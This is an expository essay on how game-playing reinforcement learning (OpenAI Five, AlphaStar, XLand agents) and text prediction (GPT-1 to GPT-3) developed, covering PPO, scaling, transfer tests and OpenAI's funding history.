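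Defenders of games could point out that games avoid several of these problems, since they offer almost unlimited practice and a clear score. Irpan agreed, and he still believed deep RL would work in time. He suggested, among other things, using RL only as a last step, after another method had given the network a reasonable starting point, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. About two years later, Tessler claimed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had dealt with most of the problems Irpan had raised. He credited this progress to a range of methods, some that needed less data and others that worked better in unfamiliar settings, though these did not amount to one dependable method.

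### How prediction gained ground at OpenAI

The labs had also considered prediction. OpenAI listed generative models and language alongside RL in its goals of June 2016. In February of that year, Sutskever had told Musk, in another of the emails OpenAI released, that unsupervised learning was one of the problems researchers still had to solve to reach human-level AI. He also admitted that the lab was "doing pretty badly with language".

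The first sign of a change came in April 2017, four months before OpenAI's Dota win. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. They set a threshold on that single unit and sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, although the network had been trained without sentiment labels. When they held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network mostly wrote reviews with that sentiment.

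Radford and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they offered a likely reason. Whether a reviewer is pleased is only one bit of information, but it shifts the odds of many later words, so a network that tracks it predicts better. If that is correct, prediction can lead a network to learn concepts that no one has labelled. But the network learned only what its reviews contained. It did poorly with sentences that described pictures, and its results on reviews of local businesses hardly improved however many labelled examples it received. Radford and colleagues suggested larger models and a wider mix of text.

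OpenAI had not yet committed to this approach. Sutskever's update to Musk two months later had headings for Dota, robotics, new games and self-play, but none for predicting text. The only language project he described was the one in which agents invented their own language. In July he expected "convincing chatbots" within three years, but he still looked to self-play for AGI.

Radford continued this work with the transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017 for translation. The first GPT model, trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, came out in June 2018. With a little further training for each task, it set new records on 9 of 12 language tests. Even before this extra training, it could judge sentiment and work out what a pronoun referred to better than chance.

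GPT-2 followed in February 2019, while OpenAI was still training Dota agents. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It answered reading-comprehension questions roughly as well as several systems trained on more than 100,000 worked examples, although it had trained on none of them. Its translations and summaries were still poor.

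In May 2020, OpenAI raised the number of parameters to 175 billion with GPT-3. A user could now describe a new task in words, add a few examples, and often get a competent answer without any change to the network. GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a standard trivia test this way and added two-digit numbers almost without error, but it usually failed to add five-digit numbers.

GPT-3 went a long way towards the flexibility that Lake and colleagues had found lacking in DQN, since it could be given a new goal in a sentence, without retraining. They had also criticized DQN for needing far more practice than a person, and GPT-3 did not improve on that. It trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which would take a person some 1,700 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Learning to predict text takes even more material than learning to play games, but people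 had already written that material.

This line of work began as ordinary language research. The stated aim of the April 2017 paper was to learn better representations of text. It built on earlier work with word vectors and sentence encoders, and it did not mention safety. Some people later believed that OpenAI had chosen text prediction because a machine that imitates people is less dangerous than one that pursues rewards, but the paper does not support this.

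The best-known argument for why prediction had worked so well is Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written outside the labs in response to GPT-3. According to Gwern, a network's predictions improve a lot early on as it learns letter frequencies and spelling, and improve further as it learns grammar. The remaining gains are small, and they require learning facts, keeping track of who did what, and following an argument. A tiny improvement in the average score can therefore reflect a large improvement in understanding. Gwern expected scale to help RL agents as well, so he did not see GPT-3 as proof that training in games had been a dead end.

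## What Dota 2 and StarCraft II showed about self-play at scale

Before GPT-3, OpenAI and DeepMind tested how far scale could take game-playing agents. From 2017 to 2019, each lab worked on a strategy game that professionals play for prize money, OpenAI on Dota 2 and DeepMind on StarCraft II. Sutskever had predicted that competition between agents, given enough computing power, would lead to AGI. He could be right that the agents would keep improving as their hardware grew but wrong that this would lead to AGI, because an agent may become superb at Dota without getting better at anything else.

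### Why these games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, collects gold to buy equipment, and works with teammates to destroy a particular building in the enemy base. In StarCraft II, usually played one-on-one, each player mines resources, puts up buildings, and commands an army that can grow to hundreds of units.

Both labs wanted games that posed difficulties board games lack, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explained in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* and Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) explained in *StarCraft II*. The Dota figures below count decisions and actions as OpenAI's agent encountered them.

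| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game | About 80 | About 150 | About 20,000 | Thousands |
| Possible actions each time | About 35 | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 100 million |
| What a player can see | Whole board | Whole board | The area around the team's units | The area around the player's units |
| Who plays | One against one | One against one | Five against five | Usually one against one |

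Long games make it hard to work out which decisions mattered. A StarCraft player may lose a battle because of a building chosen many minutes earlier. Hidden information rules out the exact lookahead that AlphaGo Zero relied on, since a Dota player doesn't know where the enemy heroes are. Dota's rules also fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's agents took each action straight from the network, without a tree search, so Dota was a purer test of self-play than Go had been.

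StarCraft also left plenty of room for progress, since even amateurs could beat the best programs of 2017. Vinyals and colleagues saw another advantage in commercial games designed to be hard for people, because researchers can't adjust them to suit their own algorithms.

### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI began with a small version of Dota in which one hero faces another. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the networks were extremely small. He promised to solve the one-on-one version within a month.

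A month later the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America. In emails that OpenAI later published, Sutskever acknowledged that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly", but added that each extra day of training made it stronger and harder to exploit.

On 11 August 2017 the bot beat a leading professional at The International, Dota's world championship. OpenAI then let other players at the event try it, and some of them won with tactics no sensible opponent would use. One tactic used creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base. The player lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map, while the player's own creeps wore down the bot's tower unopposed.

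The bot probably had this weakness because it trained against versions of itself, which had little to gain by running in circles with a crowd of creeps behind them. It could only use responses it had already learned, whereas a person who meets the trick for the first time can work out what is going on.

### PPO, the algorithm

For the five-player game, OpenAI tried several learning algorithms, and the first to make progress was one of its own. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced this algorithm, known as PPO. It addresses a risk specific to RL. The policy collects its own training data, so if one update changes it too much, the agent starts to play badly, gathers poor data and may not recover. The risk grows when researchers use the same games for several updates, which they like to do because producing games takes a lot of computation.

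PPO limits how much any one batch of games can change the policy. It maximises the average, over all the actions in the batch, of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here r is the probability the new policy gives an action, divided by the probability the old policy gave it. This ratio starts at 1. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the network had predicted. The clip function replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. ε is typically 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

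Suppose the old policy took an action 10% of the time and it turned out well, with A = 2. If training raises the probability to 12%, r is 1.2 and the expression equals 2.4. Raising the probability to 50% would make r·A equal to 10, but the clipped term stays at 2.4, and the formula uses the smaller of the two. Going past 12% therefore doesn't increase the value of the expression for this batch.

For an action that turned out badly, with A = −2, the algorithm gains from cutting the probability to 8% but not from cutting it further. If an update instead makes the bad action more likely, with r at 1.5, the formula counts the full loss of −3 rather than the clipped −2.4. Clipping therefore limits the gain from moving a probability in the right direction without limiting the loss from moving it in the wrong one. Large changes are still possible, because an update for one action can shift the probabilities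 of others.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 was the best result on each task. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, which was worse than random because one task went very badly. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training on 30, but ACER, an older and more complicated method, finished with the best score on 28. PPO appealed largely because it was reliable and simple, taking only a few lines of code to add to a standard program.

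### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's team agent, OpenAI Five, controlled five heroes with five copies of a single recurrent network, which had about 159 million parameters. Each copy had its own memory. At every step, a copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game, such as the health and position of units. OpenAI did not use the screen image as input because drawing it for every training game would have required many times more computation. The agent acted 7.5 times a second and took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, slightly less than the 250 or so that a person needs.

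Training began on 30 June 2018. The agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it wouldn't forget how to beat strategies it no longer met. OpenAI chose among the older versions using a score that fell whenever the current agent beat them, so the agent spent less time on opponents that had become easy.

At full speed, the system trained on about 2 million steps of play every 2 seconds, and each step covered 0.133 seconds of the game:

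2,000,000 × 0.133 seconds = about 3 days of play every 2 seconds

3.1 days × 43,200 = about 133,000 days, or 365 years, of play per day

OpenAI Five played as much Dota 2 in an hour as a professional might in ten or fifteen years of practice, and it trained for 180 days over ten months. Berner and colleagues reported that their model was 20 times as large as AlphaGo's and trained for 25 times as long, on batches of data 50 to 150 times the size.

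### What OpenAI put in by hand

Sutskever liked self-play because it got "something out of nothing", but OpenAI Five started with a fair amount. The team wrote a detailed reward at the start of the project, based on its members' own knowledge of the game:

- +5 to every hero for winning the game
- −1 to a hero for dying
- +0.006 to a hero for each unit of gold
- +2.25 to +6 to every hero for destroying an enemy tower or barracks

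At the start of a Dota 2 game, 1,000 gold was worth 6 points of reward, more than winning. OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side's gain was always the other side's loss. It also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% every ten minutes of the game, because heroes become so powerful that late rewards would otherwise have outweighed early ones.

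Another setting controlled how much team-mates shared. With ρᵢ for the reward a hero earned itself and ρ̄ for the team's average, each hero received

(1 − τ)·ρᵢ + τ·ρ̄

OpenAI used the name "team spirit" for τ, which set how much the five heroes shared their rewards. It ranged from 0, where each hero kept its own rewards, to 1, where all five split them equally. In tests of early training, heroes learned fastest with τ at 0, presumably because each hero's rewards were then tied more clearly to its own actions. OpenAI raised τ to 1 as training went on, since the aim was for the team to win.

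These extra rewards gave the agent feedback throughout the game instead of one bit at the end, which addressed the complaint that RL provides too little to learn from. They also made the agent's goal slightly different from winning. While debugging, a member of the team replaced 128 of the network's parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believed that training had missed this improvement because the change raised the chance of winning but not the total reward.

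OpenAI could have trained its Dota 2 agent with less human help. In a small experiment, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more games. That program could defeat beginners but not amateurs, so the experiment does not show whether pure self-play would have reached the level of the best players.

The team also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy. The limit on heroes probably mattered less than it seems, since in a separate test, training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by only about a fifth. But nobody trained an agent with 80 heroes to professional level, and much of the human players' experience no longer applied with 100 heroes removed.

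### Results against people

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in the summer of 2018 and then stopped losing to them.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of Dota commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends, at The International | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
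| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

The commentators won only one game, in which the audience had chosen the heroes. From October, the agent won all twelve games against professional teams. Berner and colleagues didn't think this proved broad understanding, since a team that plays an unfamiliar opponent for two games has little time to look for weaknesses. So in April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%).

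In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before play began. Without these games, the agent still won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses. The one-against-one bot had been vulnerable to odd tactics. OpenAI Five seems to have been much harder to trick, although players had only four days to study it.

### StarCraft II and the agents that never won

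DeepMind and Blizzard, StarCraft's developer, opened StarCraft II to researchers in August 2017, the same month as OpenAI's first Dota win. Their interface gave agents maps of the terrain and units and let them select, click and move the camera much as a person does. Agents acted about 180 times a minute. People make between 30 and 300 actions in that time, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

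The release included seven mini-games, each covering one part of StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of network on them with A3C, the algorithm used for DeepMind's maze agents. They compared the networks' scores with those of a DeepMind games tester and a professional-level player.

| Mini-game | Best trained agent | Games tester | Professional-level player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 26 | 26 | 28 |
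| Collect mineral shards | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Find and defeat zerglings | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat roaches | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat zerglings and banelings | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The agents did about as well as the tester in simple movement and in two of the three battles. They did worst at building marines, the task most like the full game, where a player has to make workers, collect resources and construct two kinds of building before training any marines. Vinyals and colleagues also generated many untrained networks at random, and the best one averaged 8 on this task, slightly better than the trained agents.

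In the full game, none of the trained agents won a match against the easiest of the ten computer opponents that come with StarCraft II. Among agents rewarded only for the final result, the best avoided some defeats by lifting its buildings off the ground, which one of the game's three races can do, and keeping them out of reach until time ran out. When the reward was the game's running score, which counts resources, most agents kept their first workers mining and built nothing.

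This was a poor result for deep RL in general but weak evidence against self-play at scale. The agents trained only against the built-in program, not against each other. Each also trained for only 600 million steps, which OpenAI Five at full speed completed in about ten minutes.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind's next StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, reached professional level in 2019 with the help of human games. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues had released recorded human matches along with the interface, trained networks on 800,000 games to predict the players' actions and the winner, and suggested that agents could use such recordings to get started. AlphaStar first learned to imitate such recordings, then improved through RL. During RL it also received statistics from human games, such as the order in which players put up buildings. Berner and colleagues, who had written the lists of items their Dota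 2 agent bought by hand, noted that DeepMind had got similar decisions from human replays.

OpenAI Five trained only against versions of itself, but DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of agents, each of which learned to beat a particular group of the others. Some trained only to find weaknesses in the strongest agents, which then had to fix them. A league like this deliberately produces odd tactics during training, when the main agents can still learn to counter them.

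According to a paper in *Nature*, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's public ladder, with all three of the game's races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players.

Many players had disputed DeepMind's earlier results, ten games released in January 2019 in which AlphaStar beat two professionals without a loss. Critics objected that AlphaStar had won some battles by moving units faster and more precisely than a human hand can. Its average rate of action was lower than a professional's, but an average does not show the short bursts of action that decide a battle. AlphaStar also did not need to move a camera, because it received information about every visible unit on the map. Camera movements made up 43% of all actions in the human games that Vinyals and colleagues had analysed, so at an equal rate of action, an agent without a camera would have nearly twice as many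 actions left for commanding its army. For the later ranked games, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera view and limited its speed more tightly.

The critics' point about information also applies to OpenAI Five. It received everything its team could see at every step, while a human player has to click around the map to find the same facts. Berner and colleagues didn't think this gave it much of an advantage, but Vinyals and colleagues had written in 2017 that researchers regard direct access to all visible units as "cheating" in comparisons with people. OpenAI Five's reaction time was close to a person's, so speed probably helped it less than it helped the early AlphaStar, but neither contest measured strategy alone.

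### What more computing power achieved

OpenAI beat the Dota 2 world champions mainly by using existing methods on a much larger scale. That surprised people who had watched RL struggle. When OpenAI built Universe, its algorithms could hardly connect events a few seconds apart, and the same problem appeared with Gym Retro in 2018. OpenAI Five was trained with a much longer horizon of about three minutes, set by a discount factor (γ) of 0.9993. Extending a trained agent's horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes improved its play further. Ordinary RL could therefore learn plans whose rewards came thousands of steps later, provided it had enough games.

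OpenAI Five could not learn Dota 2 from a small number of games. Berner and colleagues found that training on the same data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and that with eight passes the agent might never become competent. They took this as a sign of how inefficient their methods were. Lake and colleagues had criticised DQN for needing hundreds of hours to learn a game that people pick up in minutes. OpenAI Five needed tens of thousands of years of play, so scale made up for the inefficiency but did not reduce it.

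During the project, Valve, Dota's publisher, released new versions of the game, and the team enlarged the network and added heroes and items. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive, so OpenAI developed "surgery", a set of techniques for moving a trained network into a new design without loss of skill. For example, when the engineers enlarged an internal layer, they gave the new units random input weights and set their output weights to zero. The enlarged network at first behaved exactly as before, and training could then gradually put the new units to use.

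OpenAI made more than twenty changes to its Dota 2 agent and training setup while training was under way. It later trained a new agent from scratch on the final setup, which took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the original. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one, although both had the same design by the end. Most of the computing power in the original run had gone into finding out what to build.

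Surgery let an agent keep its skills from one version of Dota to the next, which is useful but far from general intelligence. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar could play the other's game. Berner and colleagues proposed in their conclusion that the same methods could master any continuous game between two opposing teams, if computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Their claim is about the method, since each new game would need a new agent. It also leaves out most human work, which has no opposing team and which nobody can simulate on that scale.

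The two projects confirmed the first half of Sutskever's prediction more fully than many experts had expected. Skill kept rising with hardware, even in games with hidden information and plans that took minutes to unfold. The projects provided no evidence for the second half, that competition would produce general intelligence, because neither lab reported what its agent could do outside its own game. OpenAI Five is better evidence for self-play than AlphaStar because it learned without recordings of human games, while AlphaStar's training started with them. However, OpenAI Five's designers did use their knowledge of Dota to set its rewards.

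### Dota and OpenAI's money

The Dota project helped persuade OpenAI's leaders that they needed far more money. Sutskever's June 2017 email asked for ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months. He argued that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and warned that experiments on the five-player game needed to be at least ten times as large as those on the small version. Musk replied the next morning that they should find the cheapest way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

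On the evening of the August win, Musk wrote to OpenAI's founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." They then negotiated for six weeks over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and full control, and the others refused. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm without him in March 2019.

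The match set off these negotiations, but the idea was older. Brockman had discussed OpenAI's legal structure with Musk in July, and eight days later he proposed adding a for-profit company for research and hardware, starting in 2018. OpenAI chose which emails to publish during a lawsuit in which it wanted to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit.

Brockman told the same story when he testified at the lawsuit's trial in May 2026. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, he said his colleague Jakub Pachocki had trained the first Dota bot on 16 processor cores. Each week, he said, the team doubled the number of cores and the bot became twice as good. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," Brockman said. He also testified that DeepMind was working on a different game but "had nothing" yet, which contributed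 to OpenAI's decision not to release its code. If he meant StarCraft, the agents DeepMind described in August 2017 support his claim.

His account of the cores fits the emails, since six doublings turn 16 cores into 1,024. "Twice as good" is harder to define. Berner and colleagues measured the effect of scale on the five-player game and found that, early in training, about eight times as much hardware let the agent reach a given level 2.5 times as fast. They thought the benefit might be larger later in training. On these figures, more computing power always helped, but each further gain took more of it than the last.

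Brockman also had a reason to stress the cost of progress, because OpenAI argued in its defence that a charity could never have paid for it. He told the jury that OpenAI's annual spending on computing power had risen from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

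### What passed to language models

Dota was one of several sources of OpenAI's trust in scale. In July 2017, before the match, Sutskever also pointed Musk to Google, which had used about a hundred times the usual computing power to design an image classifier, and to Facebook, which had trained one on 256 graphics processors at once. But Dota gave the lab almost two years of its own experience with scale, and many of the people involved moved on to text. Berner, Scott Gray, Chris Hesse and Sutskever, who all worked on Dota, were later among the GPT-3 paper's authors. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who had written a 2018 study with the Dota team on how larger batches of data speed up training, were also among them.

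The training software is harder to trace. OpenAI built a system named Rapid to spread training over thousands of machines, and used it for both Dota and a robot hand. Much of it dealt with generating training data by playing games, which text prediction doesn't require. About 30% of the cost of training OpenAI Five went to the processors that updated the network. Another 60% went to playing the games, split evenly between running Dota and choosing the agent's actions. A lab that trains on existing text can use nearly all its computing power for learning. The method of splitting a huge batch among many processors and averaging their results could carry over to text, as could the experience of keeping such a system running for months.

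PPO moved from games to language models almost unchanged. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms for on-policy RL, in which an agent learns from the recent actions of its current policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, an action is the next token, and the ratio r compares how likely the model is to write that token before and after an update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative but still starts from the clipped formula of 2017.

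OpenAI Five began with a random network and had to learn by trial and error that gold was worth collecting, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before PPO adjusts it. In 2018, Irpan had recommended pretraining before reinforcement learning. Alec Radford co-wrote the PPO paper and was the researcher behind the first GPT.

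## Whether skill learned in games carries over to other tasks

OpenAI launched Universe in the hope that an agent that had practised on many programs would learn new ones faster. The expectation that games would lead to AGI depended on this kind of transfer. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar later mastered one game each, but neither could play the other's.

LeCun and Lake's group had doubted that learning from reward could give agents such broadly useful experience. From 2018, researchers tested this directly, first with agents trained only on games and later with agents built on language models.

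### How researchers measure transfer

In 2018 OpenAI criticised the usual practice of testing an agent on the game it had trained on, because this favours algorithms that are good at memorising. The remedy is to train the agent on one set of levels and test it on another.

Suppose an agent trains on 100 levels of a game and can then solve 95 of them, but only 60 of another 100 levels it has never seen. The 35-point gap shows how much of its apparent skill depended on the levels it had practised. But a small gap can also mean that an agent is bad at both sets, as when it solves 20 of the old levels and 19 of the new ones.

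In a zero-shot test, the agent plays a new level without any practice on it. In a fine-tuning test, it gets a limited amount of practice, and researchers compare it with an agent that has no earlier training. They limit practice because the untrained agent might catch up if it could practice indefinitely. If the untrained agent needs 10 million steps to reach a given score and the trained agent needs 2 million, the earlier training has saved 8 million steps.

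The results also depend on how unfamiliar the new task is. A new level of the same game is a much easier test than a new game, and using a spreadsheet is very different from playing a game.

### New levels of a familiar game

OpenAI's first test used 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. Nichol and colleagues held back 11 of them for testing. An agent earned up to 9,000 points for finishing a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. It could practise on each test level for 1 million steps, or about 18½ hours of play. Its result was its average score over all that practice, so slow learners did badly even if they played well by the end.

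| Player | Average score on the 11 test levels |
|---|---|
| PPO, starting from nothing | 1,489 |
| A script that ignores the screen and repeats its most successful button presses | 1,904 |
| Rainbow, starting from nothing | 2,749 |
| Rainbow, trained first on the other 47 levels | 2,969 |
| PPO, trained first on the other 47 levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

Joint training on the training levels beforehand doubled PPO's score on the test levels, so some skill did carry over, but it raised Rainbow's score by only 8%. Human players, who practised for two hours on the training levels and then had one hour on each test level, still scored more than twice as much as the best agent. More joint training would not have closed the gap, because after about 50 million steps PPO's progress on the training levels no longer improved its results on the unseen ones.

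OpenAI then opened the problem to outsiders in its Retro Contest, and 229 teams submitted agents. For the final, skilled designers made 11 new Sonic levels. According to OpenAI, the winning team scored 4,692 out of 10,000 with an improved version of PPO that had first trained on the known levels. The runner-up scored 4,446 with an agent that learned every level from scratch. That team had also tried training on other levels first and found that it made their agent worse.

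Earlier training gave the winner a head start, but the runner-up's agent closed most of the gap within the allotted practice. Judging by the contest's reference scores, good engineering seems to have mattered at least as much. Prior training on other levels raised standard Rainbow's score from 3,498 to 3,843, while the runner-up reached 4,446 by adjusting Rainbow's settings and adding a layer to its network.

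Transfer may have been weak because 47 levels are too few to learn anything general from. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) tested this with CoinRun, a simpler game in which a program generates a practically endless supply of levels. The player starts at the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, for the same number of steps each time.

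| Levels in training | Training levels solved | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| No limit | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent given unlimited levels played about 2 million different ones during training. With the same amount of training, an agent given 100 levels would play each about 20,000 times, and it can do very well by remembering where to jump. An agent given 16,000 levels would play each only about 125 times, and a rule such as "jump when a monster is near" becomes more useful than remembering each level.

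These figures are for the better of two networks. The smaller one, of the kind DeepMind had used for Atari, solved only 88% of unseen levels after training on 16,000. Mazes required more variety, because the agent could see only the nearest cells and had to remember the rest. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap shrank to one percentage point only with 64,000.

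*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games in the style of Atari. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they played new levels as well as old ones. In many of the games, a larger training set also improved scores on the training levels, the opposite of what usually happens in supervised learning. The researchers thought the easier levels were teaching skills that helped with the harder ones. OpenAI had hoped for this effect from Universe, although here it occurred within a single game.

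Cobbe's team also trained agents the way an ordinary video game is played, with levels in a fixed order and the game ending when the player fails. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the team shuffled the order, it found that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This casts doubt on how much the Atari agents of 2013–2015 had learned about their games. It would also have been a problem for Universe, whose Flash games had only the levels their makers had drawn.

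Training on varied levels therefore helps agents play new ones, and it helps more with larger networks. But these agents needed thousands of levels of one game to learn what a person learns from a handful, and each agent learned only one of the 16 games. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reported significant gaps in all 16 games between performance on training levels and on new ones, for leading algorithms such as PPO trained on the usual few hundred levels.

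### New games in a familiar world

DeepMind aimed for skills learned in one game to carry over to others. Carter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the lab must keep creating new environments as its agents mastered the old ones. Making environments by hand is slow, so DeepMind built XLand, in which a program creates both the landscape and the game.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) put up to three players in a 3D world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. Each game gave every player a goal made of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent who isn't holding anything". A player received one point for every moment its goal was true. Hide-and-seek fits this format, since the seeker's goal is "see the opponent" and the hider's is the reverse. The agent received its own goal as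 an input, along with its view of the world, so a single network could play any of the games.

Most tasks drawn at random would have been far too hard or too easy to learn from. The system accepted a task for training only under three conditions:

- The agent did not already score highly on it.
- The agent reliably did better than a player who acted at random.
- The random player did badly.

This selection keeps practice near the limit of the agent's ability, as self-play does by matching equal opponents. When the researchers removed both the selection and an early reward for reaching a goal and then undoing it, the agent learned nothing useful.

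After five rounds of training, each of which began with imitation of the best agent from the round before, the final agent scored at least one point out of a possible 900 in every test task that a person could have solved. That is a weak test, but the agent also did well by stricter measures. It averaged 585 points on 42 tasks that the researchers had designed by hand, and it played Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek competently without having trained on either.

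The agent also improvised in one task where it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could not arise in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues cautioned that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply have had a habit of moving objects around when nothing else worked.

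The novelty of the new games is debatable. The agent had never played hide-and-seek, but it had practised games in which its goal was to see another player. Its failures are clearer evidence of the limits of its skill. It never scored on tasks that required building several ramps in a row. It also fell into chasms and got stuck, because every place in its training worlds had a way out.

Limited practice on the new task helped a great deal. On a range of the hand-designed tasks, Stooke and colleagues compared three agents with a ceiling of 900 points that no agent could quite reach:

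- An agent that started from nothing and practised for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes of computing, got 9% of the ceiling, and on most tasks it scored nothing.
- The experienced agent got 39% without practice.
- The experienced agent got 77% after the same 30 minutes.

In the Sonic contest, a beginner nearly caught up with the winner. Here the beginner came nowhere close, most likely because the range of training tasks was enormous and the new tasks rarely gave rewards. The result is good evidence for OpenAI's original argument that earlier experience makes new tasks learnable, when those tasks are set in the same world, with the same controls, physics and small stock of coloured shapes.

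### Learning a new task in minutes

People don't need 100 million steps to adjust to a new game, and DeepMind tried to match them with its next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA). In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that change objects. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers could hide the rules, in which case the agent had to discover them by trial and error.

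Training worked as follows:

1. AdA received a task and between one and six attempts at it, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds.
2. After each attempt the world went back to its starting state, but AdA kept its memory of what had happened.
3. RL adjusted the network to collect more reward. A policy that experiments early and uses the results later does well on this measure.
4. AdA's memory was then empty again, and a new task began.

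Researchers call this meta-RL, because the agent learns how to learn. The network's weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement has to come from what is in its memory. GPT-3 adapts similarly when a user puts a few worked examples before a question. AdA acquired this ability from reward, without human text.

AdA did better with more attempts on more than 80% of a set of unseen tasks. Its scores on 30 further hand-designed tasks rose about as fast from one attempt to the next as those of human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Typically, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the combination that worked, then repeated it by a shorter route.

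AdA needed a great deal of preparation for this. The version in the comparison with people trained for 100 billion steps, at 7.5 steps per second of play:

100,000,000,000 ÷ 7.5 = about 13.3 billion seconds, or roughly 420 years

Meta-RL moved the slow learning to an earlier stage, as pretraining does for a language model. Lake and colleagues were right that people bring years of experience to a new game, and DeepMind gave AdA several lifetimes of experience during training.

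AdA also did better on unseen tasks when it could train on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the added breadth than the smaller one. A bigger network and a longer memory both helped, most of all on the tasks where agents did worst. Similar steady gains from scale had persuaded OpenAI to enlarge its language models.

AdA still failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, where AdA was trained. Showing the agent how to do a task often helped, but Bauer and colleagues found that human demonstrations could not overcome the limits of the tasks it had trained on.

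So training on a wide range of tasks produced fast, flexible learning on the kinds of task XLand's generator could create. Both teams tested their agents only inside XLand. It is unknown whether 420 years of practice at moving coloured shapes would help an agent learn to use a spreadsheet, though the tool task gives little reason to expect that it would.

### Starting from a language model

DeepMind has since pursued the same ambition, but started from a large pretrained model, Google's Gemini. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the resulting agent, which plays in many 3D worlds, including commercial games such as No Man's Sky, and talks with the user as it plays. DeepMind reported that the agent came much closer to human performance than the first SIMA and coped well with games it had not trained on.

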